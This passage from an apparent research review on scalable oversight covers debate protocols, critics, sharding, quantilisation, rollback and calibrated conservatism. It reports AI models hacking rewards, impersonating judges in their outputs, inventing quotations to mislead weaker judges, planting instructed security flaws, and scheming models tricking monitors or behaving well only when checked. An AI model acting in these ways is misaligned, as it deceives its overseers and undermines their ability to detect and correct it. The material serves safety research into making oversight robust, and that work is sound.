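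This is hard to call benign, but the experiment doesn't fully support Gleave's picture of a hidden part with aims of its own. A willingness to do almost anything for a high score seems to be what spread. The model seemed aligned when there was no obvious grader to satisfy, and the researchers found no sign that it was trying to preserve itself, sabotage research or seek reward beyond the task at hand. Højmark and colleagues also found that o3 became more responsive to graders during reinforcement learning, which supports the same interpretation.

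Both experiments also differ from the case Greenblatt had in mind, which was a learned reward model that people keep correcting. The models in the experiments exploited automatic graders that nobody corrected during training, and Anthropic chose its environments because they were easy to exploit. A model that learns that its reward model gives high scores to long lists of references may not recognize that it is doing anything wrong, whereas one that fakes a test result is more likely to. Researchers could test Greenblatt's case directly by letting a model exploit a learned reward model, correcting the flaw with human ratings, and then looking for misconduct elsewhere.

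The prediction that problems would show early has held up less well. Cheating is often easy to spot, but the researchers at Anthropic found it very hard to detect their model's misalignment with ordinary behavioural tests. After cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release checks had not indicated misalignment this severe. The company also said that reward hacking becomes harder to reduce as models advance, whereas one would hope for the opposite if commercial pressure were solving the problem.

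Redwood Research describes how that pressure could make matters worse. Companies keep the training methods that produce models that behave well in use. This favours models that don't cheat, but also models that cheat in training and behave well when customers are watching.

### When correction comes too late

Greenblatt's argument is about low-stakes settings. If a reward model approves one bad answer in 1,000, the model in training may become slightly worse until the next batch of ratings. But if a monitor checks an AI system's actions before they take effect and wrongly approves one in 1,000 that would do irreversible harm, 100 independent attempts have nearly a 10% chance of at least one success, and new ratings will not undo the harm.

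Greenblatt drew this distinction himself. He thought a reward model that never gave a very bad output a decent score would be enough for safety in high-stakes settings, because developers could use it to block such outputs before they had any effect. Buck Shlegeris, also of Redwood Research, thinks adversarial robustness matters little in low-stakes settings but a lot in high-stakes ones, where a scheming model could trick the weaker, trusted model that reviews its actions. The scheming model may get very few attempts, though, because developers who catch one attempt can shut the model down or train a detector for the next.

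The distinction is useful, but it doesn't exactly match the difference between training and deployment. Any single mistaken reward in training is a low-stakes error, but thousands of them could produce a model like the one in Anthropic's experiment, whose later actions might do irreversible harm. Developers can retrain such a model only if they discover the problem before it acts. Training is therefore low-stakes only to the extent that developers can reliably notice what the mistaken rewards have taught the model.

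## Whether debate and task decomposition can rely on a fallible judge

Correcting an overseer with human ratings works only if people notice the bad outputs, whereas debate and task decomposition are meant for outputs whose faults people would miss. Both methods give the judge smaller questions that settle whether a piece of work is good, so it doesn't have to assess the whole. A judge that is easy to fool on its own might be good enough with this help, but much of the help comes from AI systems that may gain by misleading it.

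### What debate asks of its judge

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI system that writes a large change to a program. A second system reviews the code and claims that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The first system defends the function by tracing through it step by step. The reviewer disputes one step, which uses a software library, and the first system cites the library's documentation. The reviewer replies that the documentation doesn't match the version in use. A person can then settle the argument by checking which version is in use, without reading the rest of the code.

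A judge who saw only the code might never have found the bug. In a debate, the opponent has a reason to look for it. Irving and colleagues proved in 2018 that in an idealised setting, a judge with little computing power can correctly decide much harder problems this way. The proof treats the judge as an oracle, a source of answers that the debate can consult. To apply it to a real judge, one has to assume roughly the following:

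- The judge can usually answer the small questions on which debates end.
- Most of the judge's errors are random, so they average out if one asks often enough.
- The rules of the debate allow for any errors that don't average out.
- The judge decides on the disputed point and not on how well a debater puts it.

The third assumption is the hardest to meet. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a 2025 post by Geoffrey Irving, calls the human judge H and the surrounding procedure M, which includes choices such as when to consult the person and how to train the judges. Together, M(H) has to be safe even if H is sometimes wrong. As with copies of a model in amplification, taking the majority of several answers corrects H's random errors but doesn't help against an argument that fools H every time.

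Debate makes the judge's task easier because the judge doesn't have to find the bug. But the debaters influence which small questions reach the judge, and a dishonest debater will try to steer the argument towards the ones the judge gets wrong, however few they are.

### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

A debate can go wrong even if the judge makes no mistakes. Suppose x is the product of two very large prime numbers. A fast test shows that x isn't prime but doesn't reveal its factors, and no known method finds them quickly. A dishonest debater claims that x is prime, divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims for each range that it contains no factor. The opponent knows that one of these claims is false but not which. It challenges one of them, the dishonest debater splits that range into ten more, and so on. The debate almost certainly ends on a range without a factor,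 and the dishonest debater wins because the judge correctly finds that its last claim is true.

An obfuscated argument is a false argument whose flaw no debater can locate. According to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, such arguments arose naturally in earlier debate experiments.

Their answer, first published in 2025, is prover-estimator debate, in which the opponent only has to say how likely each claim is:

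1. One debater, the prover, answers the question. The other, the estimator, says how likely the claim is to be true.
2. The prover splits the claim into subclaims, and the estimator gives a probability for each combination of them being true or false.
3. The prover picks a subclaim to examine next and says whether the estimator's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
4. The prover earns a reward if the estimator's next set of probabilities contradicts the earlier one in the direction the prover predicted. In the last round, human judgement takes the place of the estimator's next probabilities.

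In the example, the estimator can assume that exactly one of the ten claims is false and that each is equally likely to be that one. Each claim then has a 90% chance of being true, but there is no chance that all ten are true, so x isn't prime. To win, the prover would have to pick the false claim, where the 90% estimate is far from the truth, but it can't locate the factor either. If it picks at random, it will usually pick a true claim, where the estimate is only 10 points too low.

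An estimator can provably match any dishonest prover on average without using vastly more computation, but how much more it may need depends on q, the number of subclaims per step. The upper bound on its computation includes a factor of 2^(3q), which is 64 for two subclaims and over a billion for ten. The proof therefore assumes that q is small.

A dishonest estimator can use the same trick against a true argument. Suppose all ten subclaims are true and the conclusion needs every one of them. The estimator again says exactly one is false, and gives each a 90% chance of being true. Each probability is only 10 points off, so the prover earns little by exposing any of them, but together the estimates make a certainly true conclusion look certainly false. The protocol can't distinguish this case from the obfuscated argument.

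Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore assume that the honest prover can find a *stable* way of splitting up the problem. A step is stable if small errors in the subclaims can't have a large effect on the conclusion. If each subclaim has at most a probability ε of having its answer changed, then

P(the conclusion changes) ≤ ρ · ε

Here ρ measures how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in the claims that support it. When the conclusion needs all ten subclaims, ρ is 10, because a 10% error in each can overturn it completely. The paper contrasts this with asking whether most studies support a drug, when two thirds of them do. At least a quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to change the answer, so ρ is only 4, however many studies there are.

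The number of debates needed for a useful training signal grows roughly as ρ^d, where d is the number of rounds. Three rounds would take about 64 debates if ρ is 4 and 1,000 if ρ is 10. With ten subclaims per step, challenging subclaims at random in an ordinary debate would also take about 1,000 debates, so the new protocol has no advantage when ρ is 10.

The stability assumption excludes arguments that depend on every step being exactly right, such as many mathematical proofs. The protocol may reject such an argument even when it is correct and both debaters know it. This makes the protocol less useful but not less safe, since the guarantee against dishonest provers doesn't need stability. For mathematics, the authors suggest requiring proofs that a computer can check, and keeping debate for less precise claims.

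(The main theorem of the earlier version was wrong because of how it defined stability. Three researchers who later joined the project found and corrected the error, and the July 2026 version contains the corrected definition.)

These results also hold only on average, so the judge may still reward the wrong side on a particular question. The proof assumes that the human judgement used in the last round is correct, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues list systematic human error as an open problem.

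### When a critic helps a weak judge

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* tested how much a critic improves the verdicts of a weaker AI judge. A stronger model, the proposer, solved a problem and argued for its solution. A critic, the same model in another role, agreed or disagreed. The judge decided whether the solution was correct. The comparison condition, consultancy, had no critic. The problems came from sets of 976 programming tasks and 120 logic puzzles, which computers can mark automatically.

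The researchers measured macro-F1, the average of two scores, one for how well the judge identifies correct solutions and one for incorrect solutions. A judge that approves everything therefore does badly. Adding the critic changed the scores as follows:

| Task | Proposer and critic | Judge | Change in macro-F1 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +7.3 or +14.0, depending on the prompt |
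| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 (not significant) |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 (not significant) |

In the three pairings that improved, the judge's false-positive rate fell by 7 to 10 points, while the judge rejected about as many correct solutions as before. Reducing false positives is more useful for training than rejecting fewer correct solutions, because a wrongly approved solution earns a reward.

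The researchers propose that a critic helps only if it is better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checks the critic's claims. Both conditions held in the three successful pairings, and both failed in the other two. The gpt-oss judge, for example, did its own checking in 67–82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16–31% with one. It tended to summarise the critic's opinion instead of testing it. Because the two conditions always held or failed together, one can't tell from these five pairings which matters more.

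The second part is itself a robustness requirement, because a judge that repeats what a critic tells it will also repeat the critic's lies. The critics in this experiment gave their own opinion and hadn't been rewarded in training for winning, so the results are better evidence about honest critics than about dishonest ones.

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) also found failures that a better opponent might not prevent. It examined 12 debates about logic problems in which an AI judge reached the wrong verdict. The judge's faulty reasoning caused 11 of these errors, although the losing debater had often pointed out the flaw in its opponent's argument. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) found a more fixable problem in debates with human judges. Most wrong verdicts were due to weak arguments from the debater arguing for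 the correct answer, mainly a poor choice of quotations.

### Training the debaters

A critic that trains to win may become better at finding real errors, or it may become better at fooling the judge. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, saw both. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which an AI judge supplies the reward.)

The researchers trained a model from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash class to solve mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. The judge's verdicts determined the reward, and the researchers used the correct answers only to measure progress. In one version, the judge saw only the solution. In the other, the model being trained also learned to criticise solutions, and its reward as critic was higher when its reward as solver was lower.

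Without a critic, the judge's scores rose while the solver's accuracy peaked early and then fell. The solver learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or a critic, and it did so about 90% of the time by 30% of the way through training. With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed close to their initial accuracy for much longer, and the solver kept most of its gains.

The best accuracy was 74.7% with a critic and 72.6% without one. A solver trained on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap between having no critic and training on the correct answers. Kenton and colleagues consider the stability more important than the two-point gain, and this seems right, since developers often can't tell when to stop training.

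These results depended on limiting the length of critiques. In early runs without a limit, the critiques grew much longer and the critic won almost every time, because the judge favoured long text. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but they leave less room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think that with current models, debaters in training will exploit the judge unless some rule restrains them.

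The researchers also weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its verdicts to fewer than 50 words. The critic then invented quotations and falsely accused the solver of misreading problems, and the judge often believed it. Letting the solver reply raised accuracy a great deal, nearly to the level the normal judge reached with a critic and no reply. With the normal judge, a reply made no difference. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* likewise found that rebuttals added nothing. A longer debate can therefore make up for some weakness in the judge, but here it needed the solver to expose the critic's lies, and the solver's replies also became more aggressive.

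In a further experiment, the researchers trained the critic using the correct answers. It soon learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones, but was slow to learn how to convince the judge. So a critic that can identify the right answer may not lead the judge to the right verdict.

### Splitting a long list of requirements

A judge may also miss faults because it has too many things to check. *Sharding Prevents LLM Oversight Failures and Adversarial Exploitation* (Akinwande, Kolter and Nayebi, 2026) studies sharding, a simple form of task decomposition that splits a list of requirements into groups and gives each group to a separate run of the same judge. Every run still sees the whole piece of work.

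Some of their tests used attempts to replicate AI research, each of which experts had graded on 100 or more criteria. On one submission with 116 criteria, the split judge's agreement with the experts was 0.79, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. A single judge reached 0.60, and stayed at 0.60 when given as much computation as all the separate runs combined. When asked to report what they had checked, overloaded judges listed 73–84% of the decisions as unchecked.

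An AI system could exploit this by describing its work in several ways and submitting the description the judge rates highest. The researchers simulated this with eight descriptions of the same work. On one submission, the share of unmet criteria that the single judge accepted rose from 0.080 to 0.303, compared with 0.042 when the list was split up. This was the largest difference among the four submissions, and splitting reduced the share by 0.090 on average.

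Akinwande and colleagues model the chance that a judge catches a failure as

v · g(b/n) · h(n)

Here v is the chance that the evidence can reveal the failure, n is the number of decisions in one run, and b is the run's compute budget. The function g rises with the budget per decision, and h falls once n exceeds what the judge can handle. Giving a single judge more compute raises g but doesn't change h. Splitting the list lowers n, which raises h.

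In the model, splitting also gains little when the judge can already handle the whole list, because h is then close to 1. Consistent with this, splitting made no clear difference for independent code changes that the judge could check one at a time, or for stronger judges answering 22 standard questions about clinical trials.

Splitting also failed when the attack didn't depend on overload. In tests on legal documents, a memo argued that the work met every criterion. Each separate judge then read a persuasive case for the criteria in its own group. Akinwande and colleagues tried adding an opponent to argue that each criterion was unmet. They measured the share of unmet criteria that the judge accepted:

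| Arrangement | Share accepted |
|---|---|
| Single judge, no memo | 0.33 |
| Single judge, persuasive memo | 0.51 |
| Split list, no memo | 0.26 |
| Split list, persuasive memo | 0.40 |
| Split list with an opponent, persuasive memo | 0.16 |

The opponent was less effective once the writer of the memo could adapt. After each round, the writer learned which criteria the judge still rejected and revised the memo. Over five rounds, the split judge accepted 55% of the unmet criteria at least once, slightly more than the single judge's 52%. With an opponent, the figure was 39%. With a less capable judge, it was 96% without an opponent and 56% with one. A drawback of using an opponent was that the stronger judge wrongly rejected 24–31% of the criteria that the work did meet.

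The 39% figure is worrying if such a judge is used as a source of reward, because a training run involves far more than five rounds. It would be less of a problem if the judge were used for a final check that the producer can't practise on.

The study offers little support for decomposing hard judgements. The researchers only divided up existing lists of criteria. When they broke individual criteria into smaller checks, as amplification might, accuracy stayed the same or fell on most datasets.

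### Human judges

Debate works best if the judge starts out neutral. In practice, people often know or guess which answer the AI system favours, and may trust that answer because the system is usually right. Recchia and colleagues tested two ways of helping people in this position.

In the first study, 192 people answered difficult questions with help from a version of GPT-4 that was right 75% of the time. Half of them first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. The arguments helped when the model's own answer was wrong, but gave no overall advantage. In the second study, where online research made people more confident even in wrong answers, some participants also got the model's advice on how to check its claims. The advice gave no overall advantage either.

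The researchers also re-examined data from a more optimistic study by Bowman and colleagues, in which people working with a model did better than either alone. They think this was probably partly because people knew things the model didn't. If so, the advantage will shrink as models learn more. On factual questions, people who talked to the model for more than one turn were less likely to answer correctly.

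Two later experiments tested debate on people, with mixed results. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people about unfamiliar scientific and technological developments. About half the participants started with a false belief about the topic. Reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised the share of correct answers from 41.3% to 57.6%. Discussion with a single AI adviser, which argued for an assigned answer, made no significant difference (51.3% before and 48.8% after). Guessing would have produced 50%, so even after reading a debate, these judges were far from reliable.

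AI judges improved less consistently. Without instructions about what to believe, GPT-5.2 rose from about 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from about 85% to 79%, though the fall wasn't statistically significant.

In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested whether style sways human judges. They had 369 people read debates about who was guilty in a detective story. In most debates, one side used extra length, technical jargon, faulty logic or another style that exploits a known bias. This moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards that side, whether it was accusing the culprit or an innocent suspect. None of the four styles had a significant effect by itself.

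That figure could be too high or too low for real debates. The study included only manipulated debates that had swayed at least one AI judge, and the opposing debater never used the same tactics. If both debaters learn them, the effects might partly cancel out. But training could search through far more styles than the four in the study and keep whatever works best.

### A growing gap in ability

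Even if debate helps today's judges, the debaters may improve faster than the judge. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels et al., 2025) models oversight as a game between an overseer and a more capable system, and rates both with Elo scores, as in chess. A chess player rated 400 points below an opponent should expect to score about 9% of the available points.

"Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight" estimates how performance in four oversight games depends on an AI system's general ability. It also examines nested oversight, in which a trusted model checks a stronger one, which then becomes the trusted model for the next step. With a gap of 400 Elo points in general ability between the two models, the estimated chance of successful oversight was 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for the deduction game Mafia, 10.0% for a game about backdoors in code, and 9.4% for Wargames. The chances were lower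 still for stronger systems.

Debate did much better than the other games, presumably because a gap in general ability gives the stronger side less of an advantage in debate. But it still fails almost half the time, which is too often to rely on when failure could be irreversible. These estimates come from a model of a few games, so they are better evidence that the size of the gap matters than of how often real oversight would fail.

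### What the judge must still get right

Debate and task decomposition are best at removing errors where the judge overlooks something. In debate, an opponent can point out a fault that the judge would have missed. Decomposition gives the judge a shorter list and so a chance to check every item. Prover-estimator debate also handles faults that no debater can find, if the argument is stable.

Debate and task decomposition don't correct the judge's faulty reasoning or make the judge harder to mislead. Finding more objections won't help much if the judge can't follow the correct ones, and adding a critic creates another source of error if the judge believes false ones. The debaters can also miss a mistake that they share with the judge, and then nobody will point it out. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that optimisation concentrates an AI system's mistakes among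 those that human reviewers are least likely to catch, so these mistakes could be more common after training than in a test beforehand.

A judge may be right about every part and still reach the wrong conclusion. Suppose ten experiments support a claim that an AI system is safe, but all use the same faulty measuring tool. A judge who checks each experiment separately may find nothing wrong and treat them as ten independent pieces of evidence. According to an online version of the same work, debate and recursive reward modelling have no good solution to this problem.

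With scalable oversight, a judge therefore needs less robustness, but it still needs some. It doesn't have to find every fault, but it must recognise a fault when someone points it out and reject an invented one, even after the debaters have had many chances to learn what persuades it.

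## Fault tolerance by limiting access and optimisation

Debate and task decomposition are meant to get better verdicts from a fallible judge. Gleave and colleagues put more hope in designs that limit the harm when a verdict is wrong. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* compares this to computer security. Developers can try to find and fix any bug that would let an attacker take control of a photo viewer. They can also give the program access only to the photo folder, so that an attacker who controls it still can't read the user's email. Security engineers call this the principle of least privilege.

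Least privilege always leaves a trusted core, because some part of the operating system has to enforce the restriction, and the restriction is worthless if the attacker can take over that part too. But the core can be far smaller than the whole system and do a simpler job. This helps because nobody can check everything a large program might do, but people can check a short rule about which folder it may open. Gleave and colleagues also observe that major operating systems have become too hard for most attackers to break into, while machine-learning systems are often alarmingly easy to exploit. That is a reason to build the core from ordinary software where possible. In oversight it often isn't, because most of the measures they and others propose rely on a trustworthy model or on people who can recognise harm.

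### Isolating the auditing tools

An auditing tool doesn't have to supply a training signal, so developers can keep it separate from the model it oversees. Gleave and colleagues propose that the model should have no way to query the tool, that any contact should happen in a sandbox (a restricted environment cut off from other systems), and that the results should not be used in training. Cutting the model off from the internet would keep outside attackers away, but it wouldn't protect the tool from the model, which is the possible attacker here. The tool must examine the model, but developers can restrict the information that flows back from the tool to the model.

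If an audit gives only a pass or a fail, a developer who adjusts training after each of ten audits lets in at most ten bits of information about the auditing tool. In the small training runs by Lyu and colleagues, a judge scored 76,800 answers with yes-or-no rewards, which could carry up to 76,800 bits. Ten bits can still do harm, because they are enough to pick out one of 1,024 versions of a model, but they leave much less room for learning the tool's weaknesses.

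A drawback of isolation is that developers who find a fault can't train the model on that finding. Isolation also assumes that the sandbox holds, that the model hasn't read about the tools in its training data, and that developers with an expensive model and a failed audit won't be tempted to break their own rule. Gleave and colleagues proposed isolation but didn't test it.

None of these measures work for an overseer that supplies the reward, because training uses the overseer's verdict on each output to update the model. If developers withheld the reward, the overseer would have no effect. They can hide its weights and reasoning but not its verdicts, so they have to limit how strongly training optimises the model against those verdicts.

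### Choosing among a trusted model's outputs

A model that only imitates people's work gets no reward for fooling an overseer, but it does little better than the people it imitates. Developers can use it as a starting point and decide how much optimisation to add. They usually restrain that optimisation with a KL penalty, but best-of-n selection and quantilisation limit it much more firmly.

Let P(y) be the chance that the trusted model writes the output y. With best-of-n selection, the overseer can pick y only if y is among the n samples. The chance of that is at most n times the chance for a single sample, so

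chance of picking y ≤ n · P(y)

A quantiliser ranks everything the trusted model might write by the overseer's score. It keeps the highest-scoring outputs that together have probability q under the trusted model, and samples from those in their original proportions. Because the probabilities of the outputs it keeps add up to only q, it has to divide each by q to make them add up to 1. The other outputs have no chance at all, so

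chance of picking y ≤ P(y) / q

Both limits also apply to any group of outputs, such as all those that exploit the overseer. If the trusted model produces an exploit once in a million samples, a quantiliser with q = 0.01 produces one at most once in 10,000 samples. Choosing the best of 100 samples gives the same limit.

This calculation does not depend on the overseer's accuracy, so the limit holds even if the overseer gives the exploit the highest possible score. With a KL penalty, the size of the overseer's mistake does matter. Suppose β is 0.1 and the overseer scores an exploit two points above every alternative, all of which score the same. Training to the optimum then multiplies the odds of the exploit by e^20, or about 485 million, so an exploit that appeared once in a million samples would appear in nearly all of them.

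A small KL divergence doesn't rule out such a change either, because it is an average over outputs. Picking the best of 100 samples moves the outputs by a KL divergence of about 3.6. Another model with the same KL divergence could produce the one-in-a-million exploit about 31% of the time.

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies AI safety, proposed quantilisation in 2015. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), she showed that the expected cost of relying on a quantiliser is at most 1/q times that of relying on the trusted distribution, and that no other strategy with the same limit on cost does better.

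### Where the limit stops helping

The calculation moves the burden of trust from the overseer to the starting model. With q = 0.01, the protection depends on how often that model produces exploits:

| Exploits from the starting model | Limit after quantilisation |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 |
| 1 in 100 | None |

*Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of open problems in the theory of AI agents, raises the questions of where a trusted distribution would come from and how to choose the right setting. It warns that a developer can keep improving performance by adjusting the setting until the method fails, possibly without warning. In the case in the table's second row, if the overseer scores exploits above everything else, they make up 1% of the quantiliser's outputs at q = 0.01, which a developer might miss. They make up 10% at q = 0.001 and all of the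 outputs at q = 0.0001.

Checking the starting model is laborious. To be 95% confident that it produces exploits less than once in a million samples, developers would need about three million samples with no exploits, and reviewers who could recognise an exploit. A deceptive model might also behave well during the check.

The limit covers a single choice, so an exploit can still become likely over many choices. Best-of-n selection also requires too much compute for large n, so Gleave and colleagues suggest training a model to imitate the selected outputs directly. If the imitation is accurate, the limit still holds after one round of this training. But if a developer treats the result as the new trusted model and selects the best of 100 again, the multiplier rises to 10,000. A third round raises it to a million, which leaves no protection against the exploit in the example.

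The same inequality applies to good outputs. If the trusted model would write a correct proof of some theorem once in a billion attempts, then with q = 0.01 the quantiliser writes one at most once in ten million attempts. The method is therefore too restrictive for developers who want a model to do things the trusted model almost never does. This is a serious drawback for scalable oversight, which is meant for work that people can't do or judge unaided.

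### Tests of quantilisation

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) analyses an agent that can stay in any situation it likes but whose reward signal is wrong in a few of them. The agent explores every situation, then picks at random among those whose observed reward meets a threshold. If one situation in 100 is corrupt, the recommended threshold is 0.9 out of a maximum of 1. The agent's average loss compared with ideal behaviour approaches zero as the corrupt share shrinks, provided that truly good situations greatly outnumber corrupt ones. An agent that always chose the highest observed reward might settle in a corrupt situation every time.

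*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) tested the method on three simple control tasks, each with a misleading reward and between 380 and 3,835 human demonstrations. In one task, a car had to reach a finish line but earned reward for being far to the right, and an agent trained on that reward parked on the right-hand hill. In another, a simulated hopping robot earned reward for leaning forward and learned to fall over. The third was a pinball game in which an agent could score indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers.

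Carey approximated a quantiliser by training a network to imitate only the demonstrations with the highest misleading reward. In all three tasks, the quantilisers did better by the true standard than the agents that maximised the misleading reward, which supports the claim that quantilisation limits exploitation. Compared with plain imitation of all the demonstrations, a quantiliser with q = 0.01 did much better at hopping, but the quantilisers did somewhat worse at driving and pinball.

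Carey also proves that the guarantee depends on the direction of the overseer's errors. Quantilisation gives the best guarantee if the overseer may overrate an output by any amount but can underrate one only by a limited amount. Otherwise, the average hidden harm can understate the risk. Suppose half of the demonstrations do 100 points of harm that the overseer doesn't see, and the other half do 100 points of unseen good. The average hidden harm is zero, and so is 1/q times that average. But a quantiliser with q = 0.5 might keep only the harmful half, and its average hidden harm would then be 100, even though no single output becomes more than twice as likely.

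### Restoring an earlier model

Developers can also let an exploit happen and then undo its effect on the model. Gleave and colleagues propose periodically resetting the overseen model to an earlier version and continuing with the current overseer. In a fuller version that Gleave described later, the developers:

1. save the model and train a copy of it against the current overseer
2. ask people to rate the copy's outputs, and retrain the overseer on their ratings
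3. discard the copy and train the saved model against the corrected overseer
4. repeat this until people are satisfied with the outputs, then save the new model and move on.

In ordinary training, the overseer has to judge a new exploit correctly the first time, because each mistaken reward changes a model that the developers will keep. Here the first mistake changes only the discarded copy. The model returns to its state before it learned the exploit, but the overseer keeps what it has learned about it. The exploit can affect the final model only if the overseer falls for it again after the correction. This addresses Gleave's worry that bad rewards might have lasting effects.

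Developers also get a warning sign, because they can compare the discarded copy with the model trained against the corrected overseer. If the two behave very differently, the copy may have been exploiting something. (If the correction missed the exploit, both will behave the same way and the comparison will reveal nothing.)

The scheme still needs people who recognise exploits, so it offers little help where both the raters and the overseer miss the fault. It also needs corrections that cover close variants of an exploit, and KataGo's defences often failed to cover these. An overseer with that problem could face a slightly different exploit after every reset. If each stage takes three attempts, training uses about three times as much compute, and people must rate the outputs of every attempt. Gleave expected the scheme to be much less sample-efficient than ordinary training on human ratings.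 He suggested using the size of the slowdown to measure the effect of the overseer's lack of robustness.

This version of rollback is only a proposal, but Wolf and colleagues studied a similar method, iterated training, which worked best when every round restarted from the original model. Even then, the reward model's scores diverged from the true scores in every round once the language model had moved far enough from the original.

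When Bai and colleagues trained an assistant on human ratings in 2022, they also restarted each round from the original model, which can't contain an exploit learned in an earlier round. A recent checkpoint preserves more progress but also any exploit that nobody noticed before saving it. Wolf and colleagues tried a compromise, blending the latest model with its starting point. This worked better with a larger reward model, though restarting from the beginning remained the most stable choice.

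### Adjusting caution during deployment

A developer can also leave the model as it is and restrict which of its actions take effect. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, propose a way to do this with a limit on the long-run rate of harm. At each step the agent suggests several actions and gives each a usefulness score U(a). One of the options is always a safe fallback a₀, such as doing nothing or deferring to a person. A group of overseers scores every option, and the penalty for an action is the total difference between its scores and those of the fallback:

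Δ(a) = Σ |sᵢ(a) − sᵢ(a₀)|

Here sᵢ is the score from overseer i. The system takes the action with the highest U(a) − λΔ(a), so a larger λ means more caution. It then observes the harm ℓ, on a scale from 0 to 1, and updates

λ ← λ + η(ℓ − α)

where α is the target rate of harm and η is the size of the adjustment. With α = 0.05 and η = 0.3, a fully harmful action raises λ by 0.285 and a harmless one lowers it by 0.015. Nineteen harmless actions therefore cancel one harmful one, which is how the rule steers towards one in 20.

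After T actions, the average harm is at most

α + [(λ* − λ₀)/η + 1] / T

Here λ₀ is the starting level of caution, and λ* is a level at which the system always chooses the fallback. Since the fallback does no harm, λ can never rise more than one adjustment above λ*, which limits how far total harm can exceed its allowance. With invented values of λ* = 3 and λ₀ = 0, the extra term is 11/T, or 11 percentage points after 100 actions and about one after 1,000. This limit holds whatever order the situations arrive in, even one chosen by an adversary.

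The guarantee depends on three assumptions. One is that a harmless fallback always exists, which is doubtful for something like an aircraft in flight. Another is that the overseers score every other action at least slightly differently from the fallback. They don't need to know what is wrong with a harmful action, but the smaller the difference in scores, the more often the system does harm before it is stopped. Suppose a harmful action is 1 point more useful than the fallback, and the system faces the same choice repeatedly with the settings above. If the overseers' scores differ by 0.5 in total, the system does harm eight times before λ is high enough to stop it. If they differ by 0.01, it does harm 351 times.

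The system must also learn afterwards how much harm each action did. Delays in this feedback make little difference in the long run, and random errors average out, but errors chosen by an adversary do not. If those errors can be as large as σ, the guaranteed limit on the long-run rate rises from α to α + σ. If a judge can report no harm when the harm was total, σ is 1 and the limit guarantees nothing. The method can therefore tolerate mistaken overseers only if something trustworthy measures the results.

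### What the deployment tests found

Overman and Bayati tested the method on 300 real software problems. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three solutions to each problem, each with a different amount of effort. Half the time, on average, it had secret instructions to put a security flaw in the most thorough solution. The low-effort solution was the fallback, and the overseers were ten calls to the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, each of which saw only four other files from the project.

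The share of flawed solutions stayed close to the target. Their usefulness is harder to assess without a comparison. A developer could reach any rate of flaws by choosing at random between the fallback (12.0% of problems solved, no flaws) and the most thorough solution (29.0% solved, 55.0% flawed). The last column gives the result of such a random mixture at the same rate of flaws:

| Target | Flawed solutions | Problems solved | Solved by a random mixture |
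|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.3% | 13.0% | 12.4% |
| 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% | 13.5% |
| 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% | 15.0% |
| 20% | 17.0% | 17.7% | 17.3% |
| 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% | 18.5% |

The largest difference is 1.2 percentage points, or about four problems out of 300. So the update rule controlled the rate of flaws as claimed, but the overseers added very little. The rule's main advantage over a fixed mixture is that it adapts. In another test, the share of sabotaged solutions jumped from 20% to 80%. With a 5% target, the method let through 6.1% during that period, compared with 18.2% for a voting rule that also adapted.

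The overseers seemed more useful in a text-based adventure game where the agent could gain reward by acting unethically. With a 15% target, violations fell from 21.5% to 12.7%, while the average reward stayed about the same (55.5, compared with 54.0 without oversight). A random mixture would have earned roughly 46. The results varied a lot between the ten runs, and the harm signal came from another AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5.

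Both tests also met the assumptions unusually well. The researchers knew which software solutions had secret instructions, and the fallback was free of planted flaws by design. In real use, a hidden flaw might go unnoticed for months or forever.

Overman and Bayati say their method is not well suited to extremely rare catastrophes, and recommend monitoring individual actions as well. The rule becomes more cautious only after harm has occurred, which is too late if the harm is irreversible. The guarantee also applies to the average, so a target of 1% would allow a model to behave perfectly for 9,900 actions and then do harm in each of the next 100.

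## Fault tolerance by combining several overseers

Aircraft carry backups of many critical parts so they can keep flying if one fails. Gleave and colleagues suggest doing something similar with overseers. If developers use several different kinds of overseer and a model fools all but one, that one still gives a warning. But they don't think developers can simply trust such a group, because overseers may share errors and a model could combine several tricks in one output, each aimed at a different overseer.

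### When redundancy works

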